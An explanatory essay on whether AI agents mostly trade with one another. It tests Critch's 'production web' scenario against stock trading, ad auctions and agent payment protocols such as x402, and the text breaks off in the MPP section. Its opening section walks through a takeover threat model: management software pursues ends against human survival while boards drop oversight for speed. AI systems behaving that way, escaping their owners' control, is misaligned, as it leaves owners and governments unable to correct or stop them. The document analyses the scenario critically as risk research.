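# How much AI agents trade with each other, and what it says about a machine-run economy

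## The production web story and what it predicts about trade

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account, whereas a script follows rules that a programmer fixed in advance. By late 2026 agents could pay for things through several new protocols, which made an older worry about advanced AI partly checkable. The worry is that automated companies will trade mainly with one another, need less and less from people, and eventually stop answering to them. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, called such a network of companies a "production web" and gave an unusually concrete account of how it might form.

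A payment record shows that money moved between two accounts but rarely shows who decided to move it, and the production web story is mostly about who decides. Human sign-off means that a person approves a particular purchase or deal before money moves. In a delegated purchase, an agent buys something within a budget or rules that a person set beforehand, without sign-off on that purchase. In an agent-to-agent transaction, agents with different owners decide for the buyer and the seller, and no person signs off on the deal.

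An agent that needs a weather forecast might pay one cent to a data service with a fixed price. Nobody approves the payment, and software handles both ends of it. But no agent decides anything for the seller, because a person set the price long before and the server responds to anyone who pays. This is a machine payment and, for the buyer, a delegated purchase. Payments like this are not agent-to-agent transactions, however many there are.

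### The story and its versions

Critch had worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. His post contains several stories in which humanity dies out through AI, although no single person, company or machine causes it. People in the field call these scenarios "multipolar" because they involve many powerful actors, rather than the single dominant power of a "unipolar" scenario.

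In version 1a, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software. The software analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff itself and even settle conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, which pushes the remaining ones to do so.

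Companies that are more automated close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventively, and they form a small economy by trading with each other. It includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together they can supply everything they need without input from any company outside the network. One of them then writes engineering software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

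For a long while this looks like good news, since the companies sell people plenty of goods at very low prices. The companies deal with one another so quickly that human-run banks slow them down, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators then lose the records that ordinary money leaves. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. Lawsuits fail because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare, and consumers have plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies have been pursuing ends at odds with human survival, no one can stop the factories, because they are too well defended and people depend on them for basic goods. Resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, then run out.

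Version 1b changes which profession is automated first. The software starts as a coding assistant, engineers use it to automate their own jobs, and chief technology officers are automated before chief executives. Some companies use the coding assistant to build automated negotiators to get more and better deals. Management software comes later, from inside the web. The trading network and the ending are the same.

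In version 1c, companies still automate their managers first, but some banks automate themselves instead of losing the business to digital currencies. The production web companies move their accounts to these banks. Regulators also respond more firmly, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend, why, and how it benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose significance. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

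The change of banks affects how the story can be compared with data. A production web that pays through automated banks would leave nothing unusual on a blockchain (a shared public ledger of digital payments), so low volumes on the new agent payment networks could not rule one out. High volumes there would not establish one either. Version 1a also implies that trade data is most useful early, because the companies' deals become harder to audit as the process advances.

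A much faster variant, 1d, begins with payments. A fictional company, CoinMart, issues a digital currency and wants many transactions in it, since that would raise its value. So it gives away software that bargains in ordinary language, and developers use it to build automated organisations that arrange deals between businesses and take a cut. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. The numbers are invented, but the motive Critch gave CoinMart is realistic, because whoever issues or promotes a payment network profits from a high number of transactions, whatever they are for.

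### Why the order of steps matters so little

Critch told the story several times to make a point about its cause, which he called a "robust agent-agnostic process". This is a process among many agents (people, companies or machines) that tends to run its course no matter which of them carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agnostic about who does what because different people take the lead along the way. A person who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

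In the production web, competition to produce drives companies toward the same outcome, much as a shared destination guides a group. Faster producers displace slower ones, including people. The outcome is the same whether software takes over management or engineering first, and whether banks automate or lose their customers to automated competitors. Critch described this pressure as a control loop, a feedback process that corrects course after a disturbance. If a regulator shuts down one company, or a laboratory makes one system safe, the loop remains and another company takes the vacant role. He therefore hoped for weaker competitive pressure and better ways for rivals to reach agreements, alongside work on individual systems.

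The argument depends heavily on markets being efficient. A reviewer who ranked the post among the most important ever written on AI risk still objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could answer most of this objection, and such inefficiency may only delay the events in the story. But for trade, timing is most of what we can observe. A purchasing department may keep insisting on approving every order for decades if that costs its company little enough.

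### The ascended economy and gradual disempowerment

Critch credited the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander with an earlier version of the idea. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) started with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor, workers, chief executive and shareholders all have human reasons for taking part, as does the customer, a mother who buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaced the people in the company one at a time, until an algorithm designs the batteries, robots assemble them, software runs the business and an automated fund owns it. Finally he removed the customer, leaving an economy in which the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials to similar companies, and which could show every sign of growth without serving anybody.

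Alexander also gave the smallest possible example, in which one company buys steel to make mining robots and another buys mining robots to make steel. The two could keep trading indefinitely, whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. But he doubted that this would happen except by accident, because nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop. The first companies must sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on, so every company should serve human demand at least indirectly. He worried more about long supply chains. If each of a hundred layers of suppliers makes something slightly different from what the layer below wants, the last layer's output may be very far from what people want.

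Alexander's doubt about who would buy the output applies less to Critch's version. Critch's production web sells to people, cheaply and in quantity, but doesn't need to buy from them. A network can reach that state while every company in it is still seeking human customers, because each company switches to the fastest suppliers, which happen to be automated.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) restate the economic worry without assuming a separate network. They note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP and that pay for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy coffee because others find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and the buyers have money mainly because they too do useful work. This keeps the economy roughly in line with what people want, without anyone having to enforce it. If AI does the work, people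 lose their wages and with them the means to buy, so their wishes have less influence on what companies produce.

Kulveit and colleagues' account of delegation is the part of their work that bears on trade. Companies may hand AI systems more and more of their decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and Kulveit and colleagues expected companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay well off through share ownership or government payments, but their part in economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. GDP figures could fail to reveal relative disempowerment, since output would be growing fast.

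This is an argument about incentives, and it depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption common to the gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's. Critch's story relies on the same assumption, since its management software never encounters a task it can't learn.

### The aligned firm

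Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the main objection in the comments under Critch's post. ("Alignment" is the work of making an AI system pursue what its owners want.) A company whose software serves its shareholders would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, because doing so earns them money. Christiano asked at what point such a company would start to use its resources against its shareholders. Competition explains why companies produce and reinvest a great deal, but not where the proceeds go. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made a related complaint that the assistants in the stories look misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the stories don't show any new kind of problem.

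Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost a company very little. He imagined an economy in which the average owner saves 99% of income, while one owner saves 95% and spends the rest on human ends. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the owner would keep more than that, 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%, of the original share. On those numbers, competition would not drive out the owners who care about people within any span of time worth planning for.

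Critch replied by describing how a board loses control of an automated chief executive. At first the directors meet with it regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what they want but slows the company down. So they tell the software to go ahead without them, perhaps after it has warned them that its decisions will drift from their wishes. Every board does this and wishes the others would stop, but the boards have no way to make that agreement. Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A system can be very nearly aligned and still fail as small errors compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

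Christiano disagreed, answering that a system that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment. He seems right about the word, but the reply he was answering still holds, because it depends on directors giving up their check-ins for speed, whatever we call the software. That is plausible, since people have handed over decisions for worse reasons.

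Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, disputed the bargaining step. He argued that a handful of governments hold most of the world's economic and military power, and that honest AI advisers would tell them they were heading for extinction. Governments, he noted, regulate companies and invade small countries over much smaller threats. Critch still put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures loosening control of their technology, step by step, until it caused human extinction this century. He put the chance of extinction through a takeover by a single power at about 3%, and gave no calculation for either figure.

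Despite their dispute, Critch and Christiano both thought the outcome was worth worrying about. A week after Critch's post, Christiano (2021) published his own failure scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, and described the two as similar in many ways. He also expected well-behaved companies to join the same network and make the same deals, so a large volume of agent-to-agent transactions would fit his benign version as well as Critch's fatal one. The two versions differ in whether owners can still hold the company to account and collect what it earns.

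### Five observable claims

Versions 1a, 1b and 1c of the story all predict the same five things, which one could in principle look for in real markets. None of the five depends on a particular way of paying. How much of each would be enough is a separate question.

1. People sign off on few of the deals. Critch's boards stop reviewing decisions because review costs time, so the telling case is a company that used to approve purchases and gave it up under competitive pressure. Delegated purchases are a step in this direction, but a person still sets the budget and can lower it tomorrow.

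2. The two sides have different owners. The web consists of separate companies that bargain with one another. When one company's agents pass money among themselves, that is bookkeeping, and it can produce an enormous number of transactions with no trade in them.

3. Closure is high. Closure is the share of a group's purchases that comes from within the group. If a set of automated companies spends $10 million a year on inputs and $2 million of it goes to other companies in the set, closure is 20%; the production web reaches 100%. The figure means little without a description of the group, since Alexander's two companies have full closure and so does the world economy as a whole. Sales to people don't lower it, because it counts only what the group buys.

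4. The trade reaches physical sectors: materials, construction, utilities, and the factories that turn their output into more machines. Agents that sell one another data and software still need electricity, chips and buildings from somewhere. As long as those come from companies that people run, closure has a ceiling, and anyone who controls the power supply can end the experiment.

5. Owners and governments lose the power to stop it. Everything that separates Critch from Christiano sits here, and it is also the hardest of the five to observe before it is too late to matter. In the story, force plays some part in the loss and dependence plays a larger one. An owner can empty the wallet of an agent that buys weather forecasts and suffer nothing worse than a missing forecast. The governments of version 1c have the formal authority to do the same to the production web, but by then it supplies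 their own citizens.

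## Stock trading and ad auctions run by machines

Stock exchanges and the online advertising market matched two of the five predictions long before language models could make payments. In both markets, programs with different owners trade with one another, and people approve almost none of the deals. Neither market has become a production web in well over a decade. Most of the programs are scripts or statistical models built for one task, so their deals don't count as agent-to-agent transactions, but they do show what trade between machines looks like at full scale.

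### From a signal to a settled trade

EU law calls trading algorithmic when a computer decides something about an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. For example, a trading firm's program might compare the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, which trades in Chicago, with the price of a fund that holds shares in the same 500 companies and trades near New York. If the futures price rises and the fund's price doesn't, the program treats the gap as a signal to trade.

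News of the change reaches New York in about 4 milliseconds over the fastest radio links. Within a fraction of a millisecond the program works out that the fund is now worth $600.05 a share, finds someone offering it at $600.02, and writes an order for 500 shares at no more than that price. If all goes well, the firm makes $15.

The order first passes through the broker's pre-trade controls, which reject orders that are too large, badly priced or beyond the firm's credit. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) describes these controls as a way to keep faulty orders and malfunctioning systems from disrupting the market. The exchange's matching engine then pairs the order with the cheapest waiting offer, or the oldest of these if several have the same price. That offer probably came from another firm's program. Matching usually takes well under a millisecond.

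A clearing house then becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, so neither firm has to trust the other. It adds up what each firm owes across all its trades, and for US shares the money and securities change hands on the next business day. People wrote the program, set its limits and put up the money, but no person takes part between the signal and the match.

### One ad auction with numbers

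Real-time bidding auctions a single ad space, for a single viewer, while a web page loads. The times below are rough but typical.

- 0 milliseconds: a reader opens a recipe page, and code on the page asks the publisher's selling platform to fill an empty space.
- 10 to 30 milliseconds: an exchange sends a bid request to perhaps dozens of bidders. It describes the page, the size of the space, the device and the reader's approximate location, and it sets a minimum price and a deadline.
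- Up to about 100 milliseconds after the request: each bidder's software estimates what this viewer is worth to an advertiser and returns a price, or nothing. The exchange ignores late answers.
- Within about half a second of the start: the exchange has picked a winner and the ad appears.
- Afterwards: the browser confirms that the ad loaded, which triggers the charge. The companies add up millions of such charges and send invoices, often monthly.

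Suppose one bidder represents a shoe shop that earns $30 on each sale, before the cost of advertising. The bidder's software estimates a 0.4% chance that this reader clicks on the ad and a 5% chance that someone who clicks then buys. The space is therefore worth 0.004 × 0.05 × $30 = $0.006 to the shop, or $6 per thousand views, the unit in which ad prices are quoted.

Suppose showing an ad is worth $6 per thousand views to a shop. A hotel bids $3.80 per thousand, an insurer bids $4.50, and the publisher's minimum is $2. Under today's usual rule, the winner pays its own bid, so the shop has a reason to bid less than $6. Its software bids $5 and wins, and the shop pays half a cent for one view. If the exchange keeps 15%, the publisher gets 0.425 cents. Under the older rule, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so the shop could safely have bid the full $6 and paid $4.50 per thousand.

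A daily budget of $5,000 buys a million such views, which should produce about 200 sales and bring in $6,000. In the terms used for agents, buying those views counts as a million delegated purchases.

### How much of the trading machines do

Recent official figures for the algorithmic share of trading are patchy and measure different things. India's National Stock Exchange publishes some of the clearest. Algorithms accounted for about 54% of its share trading by value at the end of February 2025, according to Business Standard (2025), and had dominated its derivatives markets for most of a decade. A narrower measure covers only trades sent from servers inside the exchange's data centre. *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026) puts these at a record 43.4% of share turnover for the financial year to that point.

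High-frequency trading is the fastest kind of algorithmic trading, so its share is smaller. An older study by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, looked at 100 heavily traded stocks in nine countries. WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report* reports that high-frequency traders placed around 60% of the orders but accounted for only 22% of the value traded. Their share of orders was almost three times their share of value because they cancel most of the orders they place. Australia's regulator put their share of equity turnover at 27% in 2015, and Investor Daily's *ASIC reports on HFT and dark liquidity* adds that they held shares for 52 minutes on average.

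Currency trading is far larger. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, surveys this market every three years. Turnover averaged $9.5 trillion a day in April 2025, according to its *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025). Electronic trading made up 59% of the total, or about $5.6 trillion a day, according to BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025). "Electronic" includes a person clicking on a price, so the algorithmic share is at most 59%. April 2025 was also an unusually busy month because of the US tariff announcements.

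Ads bought and sold by software, known as programmatic advertising, brought in $162.4 billion in the United States in 2025, according to the *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), which the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, produces with the accounting firm PwC. That was 20.5% more than in 2024 and about 55% of all US internet advertising revenue. Some of it came from automated sales at prices agreed in advance, with no auction.

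IAB counts revenue, not auctions, so any daily number is an estimate. At an assumed average of $4 per thousand views, $162.4 billion a year would buy about 111 billion ads a day, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. The number of auctions is different again, since some auctions end without a sale and some ads are sold without an auction.

Ad revenue of $162.4 billion a year and currency turnover of $5.6 trillion a day are not comparable measures of how much machines trade. Ad revenue is the money advertisers spent, but currency turnover counts the same dollar each time it changes hands, which may be ten times in a morning.

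### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

An afternoon on the US markets in 2010 showed how little turnover can mean. Share prices were already down more than 4% from the day before when they fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). (The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates US futures markets and the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates its stock markets.)

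An investment firm wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth over $4 billion in total. Its trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the finding. If 100,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, the program would offer 9,000 in the next one, and twice as many if the volume doubled.

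A rule like this works as long as high volume means many willing buyers, which it didn't that afternoon. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts, then began selling them to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all the volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the passage quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At that day's prices, they traded roughly $1.5 billion of contracts and added about $11 million to their holdings. The rule also called for the sell program to speed up in response to the extra volume.

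By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to text reprinted by Mother Jones (2010). In the same period, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to add to theirs bought about 50,000. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges.

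A five-second pause ended the slide in the futures market. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard, detected that the next trades could set off a cascade of further sales. During the pause it triggered, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not match them (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed at 2:45:33, buyers had returned and the price steadied. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. As the exchange's owner, it has an obvious interest in that explanation, but slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented that same month also date the rebound from the pause.

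Individual shares took longer to recover. Some traded for a penny because market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had left placeholder bids so low that nobody expected them to be used. The exchanges later cancelled many of these trades.

Accounts of what caused the crash differ in emphasis. In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main causes. *The Flash Crash*, which includes this survey, used the exchange's records of every E-mini trade and found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, thought there was no single culprit, since bad news from Europe had made buyers scarce before the big order arrived. The regulators' lesson, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), was that high trading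 volume in volatile periods is not a reliable sign of market liquidity, meaning the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much.

The SEC banned the placeholder bids within the year, and the stock exchanges later adopted "limit up-limit down" rules, which stop a share from trading outside a band around its recent price. Futures exchanges had used price limits since the crash of October 1987. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) lists limits for some share-index futures at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and at moves of 5% in either direction overnight. The stock market's market-wide circuit breakers stopped all trading four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

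### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Stop Logic worked because someone had installed it where orders were matched. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, had no comparable safeguard where its orders left the firm. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

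Knight's router split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to various exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted how many shares had already traded, and nobody tested Power Peg again. Without that counter, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete.

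In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight didn't require a second person to check. Starting at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and no one acted on them.

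When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

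Senior staff saw the positions pile up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to any system that could block orders. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. While the router was still running, engineers looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too. The orders continued until Knight stopped sending them, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

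The SEC had already adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset limits before they reach the market, and requires the chief executive to certify the controls each year. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. The case was the first enforcement of the rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight paid $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to examine its software and risk controls. Its parent company merged with another trading firm in July 2013.

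Knight could have stopped the router at any moment by disconnecting it, but took 45 minutes to do so because its staff didn't know what was wrong and had no instructions for when to shut it off.

### Closure and the power to stop

A trading firm's closure depends on whether the shares it buys to resell count as purchases. Suppose a firm buys $125 billion of shares a year from other firms' programs and resells them. It also spends $100 million on what it uses up: $60 million on staff, $25 million on exchange fees and market data, and $15 million on computers, buildings and power. If the shares count, more than 99.9% of its purchases come from other trading firms. If they don't, closure is zero, or 25% if we include the exchanges in the group.

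Share trading between machines shouldn't count as evidence for Critch's story. A production web has to supply what its members need to keep running, and a firm can't run a server on shares. Some of the most automated trading in the world takes place on CME's markets, and it depends on data centre cooling. In November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre belonging to another company, CyrusOne, halted trading across several of those markets, as Asianet Newsable's *CME outage freezes global futures trading after a data centre cooling malfunction* reported.

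Advertising depends on outsiders at the other end, the customers. IAB estimates that bots make up over half of global web traffic. Suppose half of the shoe shop's million views went to bots, which don't buy shoes. The shop would sell 100 pairs instead of 200, earn $3,000 on $5,000 of advertising, and cut its bids or leave. Fraudsters make money by using software to sell ads that other software "sees", but only until the advertiser notices. Alexander doubted that anyone would pay for a closed loop for much the same reason.

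People also have several ways to stop these markets. An advertiser can end a campaign, a broker can disconnect a client, and an exchange can halt a single stock or all trading. A few companies could stop most US internet advertising, since the ten largest took 84.1% of its revenue in 2025. But trading halts last only from seconds to the rest of a day. Banning automated trading permanently would be much harder, because markets now rely on programs to quote many of the prices at which people can buy and sell.

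High transaction volume therefore isn't enough to identify a production web. Programs with different owners trade enormous volumes in these markets with almost no human sign-off, yet nearly everything the markets need still comes from outside. This is only weak evidence against Critch's story, which begins with software that can learn to do things like negotiate for electricity or manage a warehouse. A program that prices futures can't do either.

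### Where oversight is already weak

Some of these markets are less closely supervised than the record of halts and new rules suggests. Currency trading has no central exchange that could halt it. Trades go through dealers and more than a dozen competing platforms, with less regulatory oversight than in other major markets. BIS found that dealers match more than 80% of their customers' trades internally, where the rest of the market can't see them.

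US government bond futures trade on an exchange, but oversight has a similar gap. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* pointed out that CME, a private company, could see most trading in both the bonds and the futures after it bought a rival in 2018, while no regulator could. It also described two market disruptions for which investigators never found a clear source, and noted that the Bank of England had said pauses in CME's trading may have worsened the sudden fall of the pound in October 2016. A halt in one market can remove the prices that traders in another rely on, so the power to halt trading is not simple to use.

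Regulators took nearly five months to explain what happened in a few minutes of trading in May 2010, even though they had complete records from the exchange. Speed and fragmentation have had some of the same effects with ordinary money that digital currencies have in Critch's version 1a. But in these cases regulators have mainly lost the ability to see events as they happen. They could still change the rules afterwards, as they did after 2010.

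### Language-model agents in both markets by 2026

None of the trading shares above separates language-model agents from older programs. In February, ESMA (2026) published guidance for supervisors of algorithmic trading that covered artificial intelligence because of its "extended use" in the field. Artificial intelligence includes many kinds of machine learning that firms have used for years, so the guidance doesn't establish that language models were placing orders. A large language model would be a poor fit for the fastest trading because it often needs a second or more to answer. It could more plausibly do research, write trading code or choose a strategy for a faster program to carry out.

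The same limit applies to advertising. An agent would miss most 100-millisecond deadlines, but it could set budgets, choose audiences and instruct the bidding software. IAB described tests of agentic media buying in which autonomous systems coordinate across buyers' and sellers' platforms. It judged these efforts to be "in their early days", with most of the progress in advertising agencies' internal operations rather than in fully autonomous buying.

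Standards for advertising agents were arriving ahead of the business. Digital Media Net's *Digital Ad Revenue Climbs to Nearly $300B* mentions that IAB Tech Lab, the IAB's technical arm, had a set called the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols by April 2026. Common protocols would make it easier for an advertiser's agent to deal directly with a publisher's agent, for example to buy a month of ad space. If no human had to approve the deal, it would be an agent-to-agent transaction, unlike the billions of auctions that run each day. We can't tell from the $162.4 billion in programmatic revenue whether any such deals took place.

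## How agents pay, and where a person approves

Trading firms settle through a clearing house and advertisers pay invoices, under contracts that people signed before the first trade. An agent that finds a useful data service during a task has no contract with it and usually no account. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published several ways for such an agent to pay. Some have a person approve the purchase with a fingerprint, while others let the agent spend from a wallet, so the last human decision may have been to put $20 in it the week before.

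Visa divides agents' payments roughly by size. Agents that book a flight or manage a subscription for someone make ordinary consumer purchases, which suit cards. Software that pays other software for one data request or a slice of computing time usually pays well under a dollar, and cards have never worked well for payments that small.

### x402 and a one-cent forecast

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402 in May 2025 as a standard for the messages in which a server sends a price and a buyer's software accepts it. Payments are almost always made in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency. The stablecoin is usually USDC, which Circle issues and ties to the US dollar. Owners hold it in a wallet, which consists of a blockchain address and a secret key used to sign payments from it.

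Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. Under the x402 specification, the purchase has five steps.

1. Request: the agent's software requests the forecast from the seller's server, much as a browser requests a page.
2. Price: the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price, the token, the blockchain, the seller's wallet address and a deadline. In the specification's own example the price is 10,000 units of USDC. A unit is a millionth of a dollar, so that makes one cent.
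3. Signature: the buyer's software signs an authorization to move one cent and repeats the request with the authorization attached. In the example it expires after 65 seconds, and it includes a random number so that nobody can use it twice.
4. Check: the server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a third party that checks the signature, the amount, the time limit and the wallet's balance.
5. Settlement and delivery: the facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain, which moves the cent from one wallet to the other. The server sends the forecast and a receipt.

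The facilitator never holds the money, and it can't redirect the payment, because the buyer's signature covers the amount and the recipient. Sellers can do the facilitator's work themselves, but most would rather not deal with a blockchain directly.

A person approves the agent's spending before these five steps begin, by funding a wallet and letting the agent use it. No person approves anything during the steps themselves, and the specification leaves budgets to whoever writes the buyer's software. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has users top up a wallet by card or transfer and then grant the agent permissions. Circle's *Agent wallets* describes assistants that book flights or pay for subscriptions within a set USDC budget. An agent with $20 in its wallet could buy 2,000 forecasts before it needed a person again, and all of them would be delegated purchases.

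An outsider can't tell from the payment whether an agent made it. The signed authorization contains two wallet addresses, an amount, a start time, an end time and the random number. It has no field for the kind of software that signed it or for the owner's name. According to *x402*, a guide from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, the buyer can be an app that a person operates, an AI agent or any other program, and needs only a wallet. A ten-line script that buys the forecast every hour leaves the same kind of record as an agent that chose it after comparing five forecasts.

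The signature commits the buyer to an amount and a payee but not to a particular item, as Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*. The blockchain therefore shows that one address paid another a cent at a certain time, but not whether the two addresses have different owners. This means it can't rule out wash trading, in which someone pays their own wallets to make activity look larger than it is. The first two of the five predictions drawn from Critch's story concern human sign-off and separate owners, and x402 records alone can't test either.

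x402 also doesn't allow haggling. If the buyer signs for less than the price, the payment fails the facilitator's check. Under the basic scheme, "exact", the seller sets the price in advance. Under another, "upto", the buyer authorizes a maximum and the seller charges for what the buyer used, which suits language model services billed by the length of the answer. Sellers can quote different prices to different buyers, such as a discount for verified users. Two agents could also bargain by some other means and use x402 only to pay the agreed price, but the payment record wouldn't show that they had bargained.

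### Why cards suit one-cent payments badly

The engineers who built the web reserved HTTP code 402 in the 1990s for a time when online payments would be routine. Visa blames fixed card fees for how long that has taken. At a common US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the fee on a $35 book is about $1.32, which a bookshop can afford, but the fee on a one-cent forecast is about 30 cents. At that rate, the fee is more than the price for any sale below about 31 cents.

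Sellers have long used prepaid credit to get around this. If a customer pays $10 by card for 1,000 forecasts, the fee is 59 cents, or 5.9% of the sale. This works well for regular customers, including an agent that calls the same weather service all day. But the buyer needs an account with every seller and has to keep money in each one. x402 removes the need for accounts and balances, which helps most when an agent uses many services once or twice each.

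Blockchains also charge fees, often a fraction of a cent, which is still too much for the smallest payments. Circle runs one facilitator that settles each payment separately. It also runs a service that collects signed authorizations and settles them together, so one blockchain transfer can cover a large number of purchases.

### Who controls x402

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that oversees many open-source projects, took over x402 from Coinbase. Its x402 Foundation began work on 14 July with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Stripe, Google, AWS, Shopify, Cloudflare and Circle (Linux Foundation, 2026). The Linux Foundation listed Microsoft as an early supporter when it first announced the plan, but not as one of the 40 members. According to the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation*, the new body handles business governance and funding, and anyone can contribute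 to the technical work.

A long list of members is weak evidence that anyone uses the standard. Card networks have good reason to join a group whose work might take business from them. Many other members sell wallets, blockchains or payment processing and have the same motive as Critch's fictional CoinMart.

The foundation can change the standard but cannot block a payment. Facilitators can, and only a few of them are large. Ling and colleagues report that in mid-May 2026, Coinbase's facilitator handled 32.7% of volume, Dexter 24.7% and PayAI 13.5%, about 71% in total. If one of them refused a seller, the seller could switch to another or submit its own payments. A seller would find it much harder to get around Circle, which can freeze the USDC at any address. USDC made up 98.8% of the dollar volume that Ling and colleagues counted on Ethereum-compatible blockchains.

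In Critch's version 1a, companies move to digital currencies, where regulators can't see what they do. x402 payments are in some ways easier to see than bank transfers, since anyone can read the ledger, though regulators would have trouble finding out who owns the wallets. They could still stop the payments, because most of the money is a token issued by a US company that has to obey court orders.

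### The Machine Payments Protocol

The payments company Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm run Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments. Stripe and Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026, with contributions from Visa. Like x402, MPP starts with a 402 reply, but the seller can take ordinary money as well as stablecoins.

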